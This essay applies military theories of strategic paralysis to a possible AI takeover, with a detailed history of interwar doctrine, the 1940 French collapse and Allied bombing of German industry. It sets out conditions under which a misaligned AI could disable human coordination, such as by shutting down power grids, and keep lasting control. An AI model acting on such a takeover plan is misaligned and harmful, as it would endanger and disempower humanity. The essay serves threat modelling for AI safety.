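# Strategic Paralysis as a Model for AI Takeover: Disabling an Adversary Without Destroying It

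## What strategic paralysis means

Strategic paralysis is an idea from military theory, developed mostly by writers on air power. They held that one side in a war could beat the other by disabling its leadership, communications and decision-making, without first destroying its army. At the end of such a war, most of the enemy's soldiers would be alive and most of their weapons would work, but nobody could use them. Military writers have argued for roughly a century about whether an attacker can leave an opponent largely intact yet unable to resist.

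The same question arises about artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An AI can be misaligned without hating anyone, if training leaves it with a somewhat wrong aim. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power and keep it. The seizure has to last, so an AI that froze the world's payments for a week would have caused a disaster but would not have taken over.

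Could a misaligned AI do to humanity what the air-power theorists hoped to do to an enemy state? If it could stop humans from coordinating, it might not have to fight most of them to take over, much less exterminate them. Billions of people with no way to organize would be in something like the position of an army without orders.

### Paralysis, annihilation and attrition

Strictly speaking, strategic paralysis is a condition in which an adversary still has people and weapons but cannot direct them to any purpose. Writers also use the phrase for the strategy of producing that condition. Fadok (1995), in *John Boyd and John Warden*, describes the strategy as a military option that "intends to disable rather than destroy the enemy." The attacker seeks the largest political effect, quickly and with the least military effort, by striking the enemy's physical and mental capacity to sustain and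 control a war. The attacker expects the enemy's will to fight to give way as a result. The paralysis is called "strategic" because it affects a whole state rather than a single unit, such as a tank company with a jammed radio.

Fadok allows the effects of strategic paralysis to be short-term or long-term, depending on the attacker's goal. That is reasonable for a general who needs the enemy helpless for the length of a campaign, but a takeover requires the paralysis to last much longer.

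He also defines paralysis partly by the attacker's intent, and he notes a rival view that the real difference from annihilation is technology that lets the attacker be precise. Intent hardly matters for the AI question, because people who cannot organize any resistance are paralyzed whatever the attacker intended, so paralysis should be identified by their condition.

Fadok compares paralysis with two older strategies, annihilation and attrition, which he takes from the German historian Hans Delbrück. Annihilation destroys the enemy's armed forces in decisive battle. Attrition wears them out, shifting between battle and maneuver until the enemy's will weakens. Suppose a state has an army of 200,000. Annihilation kills, captures or scatters most of them in a few weeks. Under attrition, the army loses men and supplies month after month until the government would rather stop fighting. Paralysis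 leaves the soldiers armed in their barracks but unable to fight because they have no orders or no fuel.

The line between paralysis and annihilation is blurry. Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, took "destroying" an enemy's forces to mean putting them in "a condition that they can no longer carry on the fight." Fadok points out that this definition fits paralysis equally well. The practical difference is that a paralyzed army still has most of its soldiers, so unlike an annihilated one, it might be able to fight again within a month.

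### Coercion, and Pape's four kinds of bombing

Paralysis differs from coercion, though the two are easy to confuse because attackers have hoped to coerce states by paralyzing them. In *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Pape (1996) separates coercion from brute force. A coercer changes the behavior of a state that can still put up organized military resistance, but whose leaders weigh the costs and give in. A victor using brute force dictates terms only after routing the opposing army, when the defeated government no longer controls organized forces that could seriously interfere. That loss of control is very close to the definition of strategic paralysis. A fully paralyzed state ends up in the same position, but the attacker doesn't have to rout its army first.

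Pape sorts coercive bombing into four strategies, according to what the attacker hits and how the damage should change the enemy's policy.

Punishment means hurting civilians, directly or by wrecking the economy they depend on, until the government concedes or the population revolts. A risk strategy threatens the same kind of harm but inflicts it slowly. The attacker begins with less painful targets, steps up the pace, and sometimes pauses for diplomacy, so that most of the pressure comes from fear of what is coming.

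Denial means attacking the troops, supply lines and weapons plants the enemy needs to carry out its military plan for taking or holding territory. Pape argues that once leaders see they cannot win, they stop accepting losses that seemed bearable while victory was possible.

Pape classifies strategic paralysis as a form of decapitation, which means killing, capturing or cutting off an adversary's leaders. The ideal campaign would hit leadership facilities, communications networks and vital points in the economy such as electric power. It would take only days because there are so few targets.

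Attackers can attempt decapitation in several ways. They can kill particular leaders and hope that the successors want peace. They can weaken a regime's security forces and communications so that its domestic opponents overthrow it. Or they can cut the leadership off from its units in the field, which Pape calls military decapitation. Only the last is paralysis in the strict sense, because the other two need a government that still works, so that a successor can make peace or rebels can take over. The aims can conflict, since a president who has lost all communications cannot order a surrender.

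Pape tested his theory on thirty-three air campaigns and concluded that denial is what works in conventional war. He repeated the judgment in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), where he wrote that decapitation rarely wins political concessions without help from more effective tools. This is evidence against using paralysis to win concessions from governments, but how much it weakens the case for takeover by paralysis is a separate question.

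Pape's findings apply to AI takeover less than it first appears, because he measures success by whether the target makes concessions. His definition of coercion excludes the *fait accompli*, in which things change so quickly that the opponent has no chance to resist. A takeover by paralysis would look much more like that than like bargaining, since an AI that had already made humanity helpless would not need concessions. The reasons Pape gives for failure do still apply, such as how hard it is to find well-protected leaders and how readily modern economies replace what they lose.

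Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, object that the line between decapitation and denial can be flimsy, since military leaders are themselves a kind of fielded force. Pape's own account gives this some support, because he describes the logic of decapitation as part punishment and part denial. He also uses "operational paralysis" for a form of denial in which attacks on fuel and transport stop an army from moving. So a poor record for strikes on leaders does not show that every kind of paralysis fails.

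Hinman (2002) points out in *The Politics of Coercion* that an attacker who tries denial and does not persuade the enemy has at least weakened the enemy's army, whereas one who fails at decapitation still has most of that army to deal with.

### Physical and psychological paralysis

A city might have a single dispatch center that takes every emergency call and sends out every police car, fire engine and ambulance. A gang that wanted to keep those services idle could cut the center's lines, so that the dispatchers would know what to do but couldn't tell anyone. Or it could flood the center with false calls, so that the dispatchers would send crews to the wrong addresses, stop trusting their screens, and eventually send nobody.

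Cutting the lines causes physical paralysis, in which leaders cannot send orders, while the false calls cause psychological paralysis, in which they cannot form useful ones. Fadok connects the physical kind with John Warden, a US Air Force colonel who modeled an enemy as five rings of targets with leadership in the middle. He connects the psychological kind with John Boyd, also an Air Force colonel, who wanted to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the enemy. Venable (2020), in *Paralysis in Peer Conflict*, draws a similar contrast between the material and the mental.

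The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A spare radio gets around a cut phone line, but it doesn't help a dispatcher who believes false calls, and it may spread her bad orders faster. The distinction also matters to the attacker, who can easily check whether a line is dead but will find it much harder to tell from outside whether a commander is confused, or for how long.

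### The argument in four conditions

Either way, the attacker must choose targets. Air-power theorists did this using Clausewitz's idea of a center of gravity, the source of an enemy's strength and "the hub of all power and movement." They looked for critical nodes, which are targets whose loss disables much more of a system than the target itself. Fadok explains that Boyd thought an enemy had many centers of gravity rather than one, and that they drew their strength from their connections with each other, so he advised attacking the connections.

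For paralysis to give an attacker lasting control, four things have to be true:

1. Dependence: the adversary's ability to act rests on a small number of targets.
2. Reach: the attacker can find those targets and disable them at nearly the same time.
3. Persistence: the disablement outlasts the adversary's repair, substitution and delegation.
4. Exploitation: the attacker has the means to turn temporary disablement into lasting control before the adversary recovers.

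This analytic frame draws on the theorists' claims, but it is not a standard list, and no theorist sets out the conditions in this form. Most of them discuss dependence and reach at length and say less about the other two conditions.

In the dispatch center example, each condition can hold or fail. Suppose the gang disables the center at six in the morning and it stays out of operation for a full day.

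Fire crews depend on the center if they move only when it tells them to. But each station may have its own telephone number, and a captain who sees smoke from the window may be allowed to send an engine without asking. The more the stations can act on their own, the less the loss of the center matters. Decapitation assumes that without the leadership, in Pape's words, "the whole house of cards comes down." Whether it does depends on how the target works, however good the attacker's weapons are.

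Now suppose that the city keeps a backup center in a suburb. The gang has to know about it and disable both sites within minutes of each other, or the dispatchers will drive to the backup and resume work. This problem of reach is worse when the targets are people. Pape notes that national leaders are often well guarded even in peacetime, and that an attacker needs very detailed intelligence about their movements, which can change without warning.

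Suppose the gang succeeds and both sites are out of service. By noon, hospitals are calling fire stations directly, police captains have divided the city into patrol areas, and the neighboring county is answering emergency calls. The hospitals' direct calls and the county's help are examples of substitution, which means replacing a lost input, route or leader with another that does the same work. The captains' patrol areas are an example of delegation. The paralysis ends around noon, even though the building is still out of service at midnight. Paralysis lasts only as long as the function is lost, and damage to the target is only a rough guide to how long that will be.

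Six hours is plenty of time for the gang to empty a warehouse, but to rule the city it would have to occupy the police stations, disarm several hundred officers and get the residents to obey, all before noon. The city still has every officer, car and gun it had yesterday. Military decapitation, as Pape describes it, also requires the attacker to still attack the enemy's leaderless forces, which should then collapse "under even light military pressure."

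Persistence and exploitation depend on each other, because the attack works only if the attacker gains lasting control before the adversary recovers the ability to resist. An attacker can win by taking control faster or by slowing the recovery, for instance by striking again whenever a repair crew finishes. Because the four conditions affect one another, it would be a mistake to give each a fixed probability and multiply. A city with one dispatch center and no habit of local initiative is easier to disable and probably also slower to recover, while an attacker who can take control in an hour needs the paralysis to last only slightly longer than that.

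### Whether paralysis spares people

The four conditions set no limit on how many people die. Fadok treats nonlethal intent as the distinguishing mark of paralysis, but he adds that this intent does not rule out destruction or deaths; the attacker only tries to limit them. In the city with the disabled dispatch center, nobody fires a shot, yet a man whose heart stops may die because no ambulance comes.

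The effect is much larger for a whole country. Pape explains that destroying power grids, refineries, water and sewer systems and transport makes it harder for a nation to distribute and refrigerate food, purify water and heat homes, and that poverty, disease and hunger increase over time. The same damage may hardly affect the army, because military units need little electricity and keep backup generators and fuel reserves. Pape therefore expects such attacks to mainly harm civilians in a short war.

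An attacker could kill a great many people by disabling a society's systems and still fail to paralyze its armed forces. It is also possible, at least in principle, to paralyze the armed forces without mass deaths, by disabling the chain of command and leaving the waterworks running. Causing one effect without the other is harder when people rely on the same systems to organize and to survive. For example, a misaligned AI that shut down a power grid to stop people from organizing would also shut down the pumps that bring them clean water.

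## Theories of paralysis from 1918 to 1940

The modern theory of paralysis grew out of the First World War, in which armies lost hundreds of thousands of men to gain a few miles. Several officers who survived it looked for a part of the enemy whose failure would stop the rest from working, but they disagreed about which part that was. When Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, admirers of these theories took it as proof.

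### Fuller's attack on the brain

J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer with the British tank force, saw the German offensives of spring 1918 drive the Allies back. According to Venable, he concluded that the Allies had retreated mainly because their commanders were paralyzed. Fuller compared an army to a body, with the commander and staff as its brain. He likened killing its soldiers one by one to bleeding a man through small cuts, and preferred to attack the command, which he likened to a shot through the head.

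Plan 1919 was Fuller's scheme for paralyzing the German army the following year. It called for 2,600 heavy and 400 medium tanks to break through along a 90-mile front. The National Interest's *Germany Almost Became The Victim of the World's First Blitzkrieg* points out that this is more tanks than Germany used against France in 1940. Another 800 medium tanks would drive for the headquarters of divisions, corps and armies. In the passages that Wikipedia's *Plan 1919* quotes, bad news from the rear confuses the German troops and then panics them before the main assault begins. Fuller also expected aircraft to wreck the enemy's communications and bases.

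Suppose a division loses contact with its corps. Its commander doesn't know whether the divisions on either side are still there, and nobody tells the reserves to move. A division that could have held for two days may retreat in an afternoon, with most of its men unhurt.

The war ended before anyone could try the plan, which depended on a fast tank still in development. The spring offensives were also an odd basis for the theory. The Germans suffered 239,000 casualties, only 9,000 fewer than the British and French, and were left with a longer front that was open to attack from the side. The Allied commanders recovered from whatever paralysis they had suffered and went on to win the war.

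Fuller never thought that confusion alone would win. The historian Brian Holden Reid, in an essay in Mahnken and Maiolo's *Strategic Studies* (2008), shows that Fuller always planned for a decisive battle. In his plan, the attacker pins the enemy's front so that it can't turn around, sends tanks into the enemy's rear, and then chases the broken army. In 1922 Fuller said that victory came from the pursuit rather than the attack.

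### Liddell Hart's indirect approach

Basil Liddell Hart, a British veteran turned military writer, also wanted to paralyze armies but hoped to avoid battle. In his indirect approach, an attacker goes where the enemy does not expect him, such as to the supply lines far behind the front. The opposing commander feels trapped, and his army loses its fighting power although it has barely fought.

In 1925 Liddell Hart applied the idea to whole countries. Fadok quotes his prediction that a swift and powerful air attack could paralyze a country's "nerve system" within hours, or at most days. Liddell Hart later wrote that killing a soldier removes one man, while frightening him spreads panic. Venable compares this to an unsupported claim by Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to material.

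Fuller told Liddell Hart in 1929 that the indirect approach was "a necessary evil." He said that if he had a pistol and a ruffian had none, he would attack him directly, and that he would circle only if they both had knives. The two men disagreed about how much confusion could achieve without soldiers to follow it up.

Reid describes a battle in Libya in November 1941 that counted against both theories. Erwin Rommel, the German commander, sent his tanks deep into the British rear to unnerve the opposing general. They caused chaos and nearly killed the general, but the British fighting units didn't panic. They used the time to recover while Rommel's thrust broke up into scattered actions, and Rommel had to retreat. In the Soviet Union that year, surrounded troops fought desperately to break out, although under Fuller's theory they should have given up. Fuller conceded in 1943 that he had overstated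 how far demoralization would replace destruction.

### Bombing cities and bombing industries

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian officer Giulio Douhet proposed to ignore the enemy's army almost entirely. He wanted bombers to destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground and then attack its cities. Explosives would break the buildings open, incendiaries would set them alight, and poison gas would keep the firefighters away.

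He worked out how many planes this would take. He assumed that 100 kilograms of bomb filling destroys everything within 25 meters. A circle 500 meters across has ten times that radius and a hundred times the area, so destroying everything in it would take 10 tons of filling. The metal casings would add another 10 tons. A squadron of ten planes carrying two tons each could deliver that. A fleet of 1,000 bombers would make up a hundred such squadrons, and if half flew each day, they could destroy fifty city centers daily.

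The rest of the chain is psychological. News of the first attacks reaches cities not yet bombed. Workers flee to the countryside and public services stop, until the people rise up and demand peace, perhaps before their army has mobilized. Douhet thought such a war might be more humane than earlier ones because it would be short. He argued that a quarter of the destruction of the world war would have been enough if it had happened in eight days.

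Douhet's own example makes this hard to believe. Austro-Hungarian planes dropped about 75 tons of bombs on the town of Treviso over two and a half years. The first raids killed 30 civilians, and most of the other residents had time to leave. Douhet calculated that the same weight of bombs, including gas and incendiaries, would have left very few survivors if dropped in one day. His imagined fleet could have done that to a dozen such towns every day, so a government that held out for even a month would have lost an enormous number of people.

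Douhet also had little evidence that terror leads to surrender. He cited a funeral for bombing victims in Brescia, where a mourner mistook a bird for an enemy plane and set off a panic. The panic shows that people were afraid of bombing, but not that they would overthrow their government. In Pape's terms, Douhet's plan is mostly punishment. It needs a government that can still make peace, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that society would break down completely.

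Billy Mitchell, an American general, called the enemy's main army "a false objective." Aircraft could fly over it, and he wanted them to strike the vital centers at the very beginning of a war. By vital centers he meant the cities, industries and transport that kept a country fighting. Air & Space Forces Magazine cautions that this idea captures only a fragment of Mitchell's experience with air power. He had commanded large air operations in support of ground troops in 1918.

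Instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School tried to work out which centers were vital. They never put their theory, which became known as the industrial web theory, in a single document, so West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, reconstructs it from lecture notes and other records. Muir Fairchild, one of the instructors, taught in 1939 that a modern economy depends on each of its parts continuing to work. For example, bombers can stop a region's steel mills, and then the factories that need steel, by destroying only the region's power stations.

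The instructors expected this to end a war in two ways. Civilians would find daily life so difficult that they would press their government to make peace, and the army would run out of munitions. West says that breaking the population's will was the main purpose and reducing production was the backup. The school rejected direct attacks on civilians, partly because it considered them inhumane and partly because it thought their effects were temporary. Fairchild wanted economists and statisticians to choose the targets in peacetime.

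Fairchild based his view of economic fragility largely on the United States during the First World War. Mobilization caused shortages, rising prices, congested transport and labor unrest, even though nobody bombed American factories. He concluded that an economy could not bear a real attack. But the American economy kept supplying the war despite these problems, which could equally suggest that economies are good at coping. The bombing of Germany and Japan would soon provide a better test.

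| Theorist | Target | How the enemy fails | Expected speed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller | Headquarters and the army's rear | Troops without direction panic, and the attacker destroys or captures them | Almost at once | Fewer than in trench warfare |
| Liddell Hart | Supply lines, communications and the commander's mind | The commander feels trapped and gives up | Hours or days, for an air attack on a country | Few, since there is little battle |
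| Douhet | City populations | Terrified civilians force a surrender | Days | Very many at first, but fewer than in a long war |
| Mitchell | Vital centers | The country can no longer support its army | Fast, from a blow at the outset | Fewer than in a ground war |
| Air Corps Tactical School | A few essential industries | The economy fails, and civilians demand peace | Gradual, as the effects add up | Few from the bombs themselves |

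Fuller's theory is the only one in the table in which an army is ready to exploit the enemy's confusion. In the others, the enemy is expected to give up or collapse largely on its own.

### The breakthrough at Sedan

France had more tanks than Germany in May 1940. The Allies expected the main attack to come through Belgium and sent many of their best divisions north to meet it. A German army group attacked there and kept those divisions busy while most of the German armor came through the Ardennes, wooded hills that French commanders thought too difficult for a quick advance. The armor reached the river Meuse at Sedan in three days.

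On 13 May, after hours of bombing, German infantry crossed the river in rubber boats. That evening a rumor spread among French gunners several miles behind the front that German tanks were already upon them, though no German tank had crossed the river. Many of the gunners fled, and the headquarters of the division holding Sedan moved back and lost touch with much of its force.

According to Theatrum Belli's *a lire les fondations de la science de la guerre*, a French essay in praise of Fuller, General Heinz Guderian stood on the riverbank at 7:20 the next morning and watched his armored divisions start to cross on one floating bridge while Allied aircraft bombed it. French commanders had been preparing a counterattack with tanks and infantry since the previous evening. But the divisional commander spent much of the night waiting for orders and trying to reach his superiors, and his troops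 only moved off at about 7:30. A few hours earlier they would have met tired infantry with no tanks, but now they met Guderian's armor, which drove them back.

A stronger French armored force arrived later that day. Its commander put off his attack and spread his tanks along the line to block roads.

The French army had trained for slow, carefully planned battles in which units waited for orders from above. Its supreme commander, Maurice Gamelin, worked from a fortress outside Paris that had no radio, so he relied on telephones and couriers, and he usually left the fighting to another general at a separate headquarters. He did not propose an attack on the German columns from the north and south until 19 May. The government dismissed him that day, and his successor suspended the plan so that he could see the front for himself. On 20 May German tanks reached the English Channel and cut off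 the Allied armies in Belgium.

The French defeat in May 1940 looks very much like a collapse of command. On 15 May the French prime minister telephoned Winston Churchill and told him France was beaten, when most French divisions were still intact. Reid calls Fuller's account of pinning the enemy's front and striking behind it a "remarkably clairvoyant sketch" of German methods.

### Was there a blitzkrieg?

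Historians have since questioned whether the Germans were following a theory. Venable notes that scholars disagree about where the word "blitzkrieg" came from, and that armies across the West hoped for a quick knockout blow between the wars. She cites Robert Doughty, an army officer and historian who set out to debunk blitzkrieg as a myth. She also cites Ernest May, who attributed the German victory to Hitler's gamble against his generals' advice and the Allies' failure to imagine an attack through the Ardennes.

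The German campaign of 1940 supports the skeptics. Only ten German divisions were armored, and most of the army walked, with horses pulling its supplies. On 17 May Guderian's superior ordered him to halt, and Guderian offered to resign. Commanders who shared a settled doctrine of deep armored thrusts would have been unlikely to argue about whether to make one.

Theatrum Belli says that Guderian was simply carrying out an updated Plan 1919. Guderian acknowledged a debt to Fuller, but his tanks drove for the coast instead of seeking out French headquarters. Air-power enthusiasts also claimed the victory. In a footnote to Douhet's book, his English translator credited bombing with breaking the will of France and several other countries. The six-week campaign is weak evidence for either theory, because tank theorists and bomber theorists could both find their own ideas in it.

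Still, an attacker can paralyze an enemy without having planned to. May's argument is a bigger problem for the paralysis theory, because it could explain the defeat without paralysis. The French had sent much of their mobile reserve north, so even a quick and confident Gamelin would have had few troops to send to Sedan. The failed counterattack of 14 May suggests that slow command mattered too, since those troops were close by but arrived hours late. The Germans probably needed both the misplaced reserve and the slow command to win.

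At least 27,000 German and 55,000 French soldiers died in the campaign, so paralysis did not take the place of killing either. Venable argues more generally that the famous examples of paralysis through maneuver often depended on heavy losses of men and equipment.

### Which conditions held in 1940

The dependence condition largely held, since French units relied on instructions from a few senior headquarters and local commanders often waited when instructions were late. But the French were so vulnerable because of this habit of waiting, and a faster army with the same headquarters might have coped.

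The reach condition held only in part. Fuller had wanted to find and disable the main enemy headquarters at nearly the same time, and the Germans never did this to the French. They moved so fast that orders from those headquarters were out of date on arrival. Near Sedan this had much the same effect as disabling the headquarters, but the French high command survived and could still learn.

The French did learn, and by early June they had formed a new line along the Somme and Aisne, where many units fought stubbornly. The persistence condition therefore held for perhaps two or three weeks. By then France had lost many of its best divisions in the north, and the new line was too thin to last.

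The exploitation condition was met most clearly. Guderian turned two of his divisions west on 14 May, the day his tanks crossed the river, without waiting to secure the bridgehead. He reached the sea six days later, and infantry followed to hold the ground. If the Germans had paused at Sedan for two weeks, the French could have brought up reserves and repaired their chain of command. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

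German ground forces could not follow the British across the Channel. Britain had lost most of its army's heavy equipment, and its main ally had collapsed, but the British had time to reorganize and kept fighting.

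## Critical targets and substitution in the bombing of Germany and Japan

Between 1943 and 1945, American and British bombers tried to cripple the German war economy by destroying what it seemed least able to do without. The campaign directly tested the dependence condition, and investigators examined the results factory by factory.

The American instructors who developed industrial web theory thought a modern economy was full of critical nodes, such as power stations. But losing one station matters much less if factories can draw power from the next region. To find critical nodes, a planner therefore has to know who supplies whom, what the customers would do if the supply stopped, and how quickly they could do it.

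### The Strategic Bombing Survey

In November 1944 the US Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what the bombing had achieved. It had places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its field teams followed close behind the Allied armies to reach records before they were lost or burned, and four members died doing this. German officials had hidden some of the papers. The teams inspected several hundred plants, cities and other areas, and interrogated thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving political and military leaders. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints the survey's summaries.

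The investigators compared a plant's output figures with the dates and weight of the raids, then asked the managers what had happened. This works well for one factory but less well for a whole country, because nobody knows what Germany would have produced without the bombing. By the winter of 1944 Germany was losing territory, coal and fuel all at once, and the Survey admitted that it could not separate the effect of the later city raids from that of these other losses. Its teams also had no access to targets in Soviet-held territory. The witnesses had lost the war and were talking to the victors, and Harrison and Voth (2025) warn in *War of attrition* that it is hard to find a German source with a clear reason to tell the truth.

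A smaller British survey compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped. Output rose in both groups between April 1943 and June 1944. In the bombed towns, total output fell 13.7 percent short of the other group, but war production fell only 6 percent short, which suggests the Germans were protecting war production at the expense of civilian goods. The comparison leaves out any harm that spread from the bombed towns to the others, such as factories delayed by missing parts, so the true loss may have been larger.

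Broadberry and Harrison point out in *Economic Warfare and Sanctions since 1688* (2026) that most of what scholars think they know about attacks on economies comes from investigations of Germany by the countries that had just defeated it. The evidence is unusually detailed, but it mostly concerns one country in two wars.

### Ball bearings

Ball bearings let shafts and wheels turn with little friction, and German weapons makers used them widely. About half of Germany's supply came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt, which made them an ideal critical node on paper. But Arthur Harris, the head of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, dismissed such bottlenecks as "panacea targets" and doubted that his crews could even find the town at night, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*.

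On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt by day, and 36 were lost. Production there in September was 35 percent of its earlier level. On 14 October the Americans sent 228 bombers, which flew the last part of the route without fighter escort. They lost 62, and another 138 came back damaged. At that loss rate of 27 percent per mission, a force has just over half its aircraft left after two missions and just over a quarter after four. The Americans stopped making deep raids without escorts and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

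In that time, the Germans appointed an official with unlimited power to requisition workers and materials, drew on large stocks, and spread production over smaller sites. Designers substituted other types of bearing wherever they could, and Sweden supplied perhaps a tenth of what Germany needed. The bombs had also damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside them. Despite further raids, bearing production was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production.

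Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later said that continuous attacks on the bearing plants would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it after four. He knew the industry better than anyone in the Allied air forces, but he was guessing about a campaign that never took place, and he made little allowance for his own officials' skill at improvising. If he was right, the Schweinfurt raids failed mainly because the bombers could not keep up the attacks.

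### Olson's substitution argument

In 1962 the economist Mancur Olson offered a more general explanation, which the economic historian Mark Harrison sets out in a column for VoxEU. Allied analysts had assumed that production needs inputs in fixed proportions, so that losing half the bearings would mean losing half the tanks. Economists call these proportions fixed coefficients. Olson objected that people change how they make things when an input runs short.

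Suppose a country makes 100,000 bearings a month, and 40,000 of them go into weapons that will not work with anything else. The other 60,000 go where a plain bearing would do. A raid then destroys half the output. On the recipe view, weapons production falls by half. On Olson's view it need not fall, because 50,000 bearings are left and the weapons need only 40,000. Weapons production has to fall only if the bombers destroy more than 60 percent of the supply. If they destroy 70 percent, leaving 30,000 bearings, it falls by a quarter.

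Olson extended the argument to food in a book the following year. Before the war Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, and German submarines helped to cut its food imports by about half. Yet the average Briton's diet fell only from about 3,000 calories a day to between 2,800 and 2,900. Farmers plowed up pasture for crops, and people ate more bread and potatoes and less sugar. Olson argued that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury," and that a rich country puts almost everything to some luxury uses.

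He didn't conclude that bombing factories was pointless. Substitution takes resources, and substitutes run out sooner in a poor country or when an attacker cuts off nearly the whole supply. Moving 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944 took more than 70 percent of Germany's available construction materials. According to German sources, dispersal reduced the output of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half of its potential from the summer of 1943 to early 1944.

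### Synthetic oil

Germany had very little natural oil, so it had built plants to make fuel from coal. By 1944 sixteen of these plants, three of them minor, produced all of its aviation gasoline. American bombers began attacking the plants on 12 May. Fuel production at the plants fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation gasoline production fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

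The Germans repaired these plants as energetically as they had the bearing works, with up to 350,000 people on the job. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. Bombers hit it again on 28 May, and by early July it had recovered to 75 percent of capacity. Further raids stopped it for two days on 7 July and for three days on 20 July. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times in all and held it to an average of 9 percent of capacity. They dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, about one and a half times what they dropped on Schweinfurt's bearing works during the whole war.

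The Germans could not find a way around the loss of synthetic oil, as they had with bearings, because a synthetic oil plant was a huge, complicated structure that engineers could not easily break up and move. Aircraft also had no other fuel. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, adds that synthetic fuel was already Germany's substitute for imported oil, so the Germans had used up their best alternative before the bombing began. In August 1944 the Red Army occupied Romania, which had been Germany's main foreign supplier of oil. German fuel stocks were nearly gone within six months.

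The German air force cut back pilot training. In December the army attacked in the Ardennes with too little fuel to finish the operation, counting on capturing Allied supplies, and many tank units ran out. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks had no gasoline and the Red Army overran them. These units, with working tanks they could not drive, were about as close to the air-power theorists' ideal as anything in the war.

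### Railways and canals

Coal powered most of the German economy, and it traveled by rail and water. Trucks carried less than 3 percent of commercial freight. Heavy attacks on rail yards, bridges and trains began in September 1944, and that month bombers also closed the two canals that linked the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, with the north coast and central Germany. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week in mid-August, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Locomotives burned coal too, so the drop in coal deliveries disrupted the railways further. Their coal supply fell from 18 days' worth in October to four and a half in February.

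The British survey compared 31 railway districts. Traffic collapsed in the 23 that the Allies had bombed heavily and held up in the other eight. War production fell a month or two after railway traffic did. Harrison concedes that ten monthly figures, from a time when everything was failing at once, are weak evidence for this link.

His explanation for the collapse is still persuasive. When Schweinfurt's output of bearings fell, trains could bring stocks and machines from elsewhere. Once the trains stop, a factory can't get substitutes even if they exist. In *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, Mierzejewski (2017) likewise treats the railway as central to Speer's production system, and says Allied strategists were slow to see this.

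The two surveys disagreed about which campaign mattered more. The Americans thought the Allies should have bombed oil sooner and more often. The British thought the attack on the railways had done more to cut off the fuel. Solly Zuckerman, the British report's lead author, had championed railway bombing during the war, so he was not neutral on the question.

Oil and transport are the best reply to Olson, and he accepted oil as a case in which substitution reached its limit. Oil supports the theorists more strongly, because sixteen fuel plants are a small number of targets. Transport supports them less, because an attacker who has to hit nearly everything has not found a critical node in their sense. The railways were indispensable as a whole, but no single yard or bridge was, and the Allies put more than a quarter of their bombing effort into transport.

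Electric power might have been a better example. Allied planners mostly left it alone because they expected the Germans to switch current from one region to another. The Survey concluded that they were wrong and calculated that destroying 45 large power plants would have removed almost 40 percent of Germany's generating capacity. Nobody tested this at the time, although Russia has since repeatedly attacked Ukraine's electricity grid.

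### German output and morale

German armaments production grew through most of the bombing. On an index that starts at 100 in early 1942, it passed 230 by mid-1943, paused there until early 1944, and went above 300 that summer. Speer's ministry compiled the index and had a strong incentive to inflate it. The index left out the contribution of occupied Europe and did not adjust for falling quality. Harrison and Voth still consider the growth largely real. They compare the growth with British estimates of what German plants could have made, after allowing for lost territory.

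| Period | Bombs on economic targets, per quarter | Bombs on transport, per quarter | Shortfall in war production, in index points per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941 to March 1943 | 7,000 tons | 1,000 tons | None |
| April 1943 to June 1944 | 81,000 tons | 27,000 tons | 16 |
| July 1944 to March 1945 | 285,000 tons | 113,000 tons | 123 |

Between the second period and the third, the weight of bombs grew about three and a half times and the shortfall almost eightfold. This is roughly what Olson's argument predicts, because damage has little effect until the slack is used up and a large effect after that. The Allies had also switched to better targets by then, so the table can't show how much of the larger shortfall came from the extra tonnage.

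The Survey called Allied air power "decisive" in Western Europe. John Kenneth Galbraith, one of its directors, later wrote in Outlook India that the bombing of German industry, transport and cities had been "gravely disappointing." Both judgments make sense if the first refers mainly to the last nine months and the second to the years before.

The theorists had also expected civilians to force their governments to make peace. The Survey found that bombing lowered German morale. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and most of all wanted the war to end, but they kept going to work. The Survey attributed this partly to the power of a police state, where unhappy people seldom acted on their discontent. Morale was not much lower in heavily bombed towns than in lightly bombed ones.

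A more recent study, co-authored by Voth and described by Harrison and Voth, used treason trials to trace resistance groups in 911 German towns. About 12 percent of the bombed towns had such a group, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the others. Bombers targeted big cities, where resistance was probably more likely anyway, but new groups were also more than twice as likely to form in months when a town was bombed as in months when it wasn't. So bombing probably did stir up some resistance, though none of it came close to overthrowing the regime.

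### Japan in 1945

Japan imported much of its oil, ore and food by sea, so its economy depended on merchant ships as Germany's did on railways. By 1944, American submarines had largely cut Japan's trade with its occupied territories. Harrison cites the Survey's view that the blockade alone would have halved Japanese war production by August 1945. From March 1945, American bombers also burned Japanese cities, and one night's raid on Tokyo killed roughly 80,000 to 100,000 people. Many of the factories that burned were already short of materials, so it is hard to say how much the fires reduced production.

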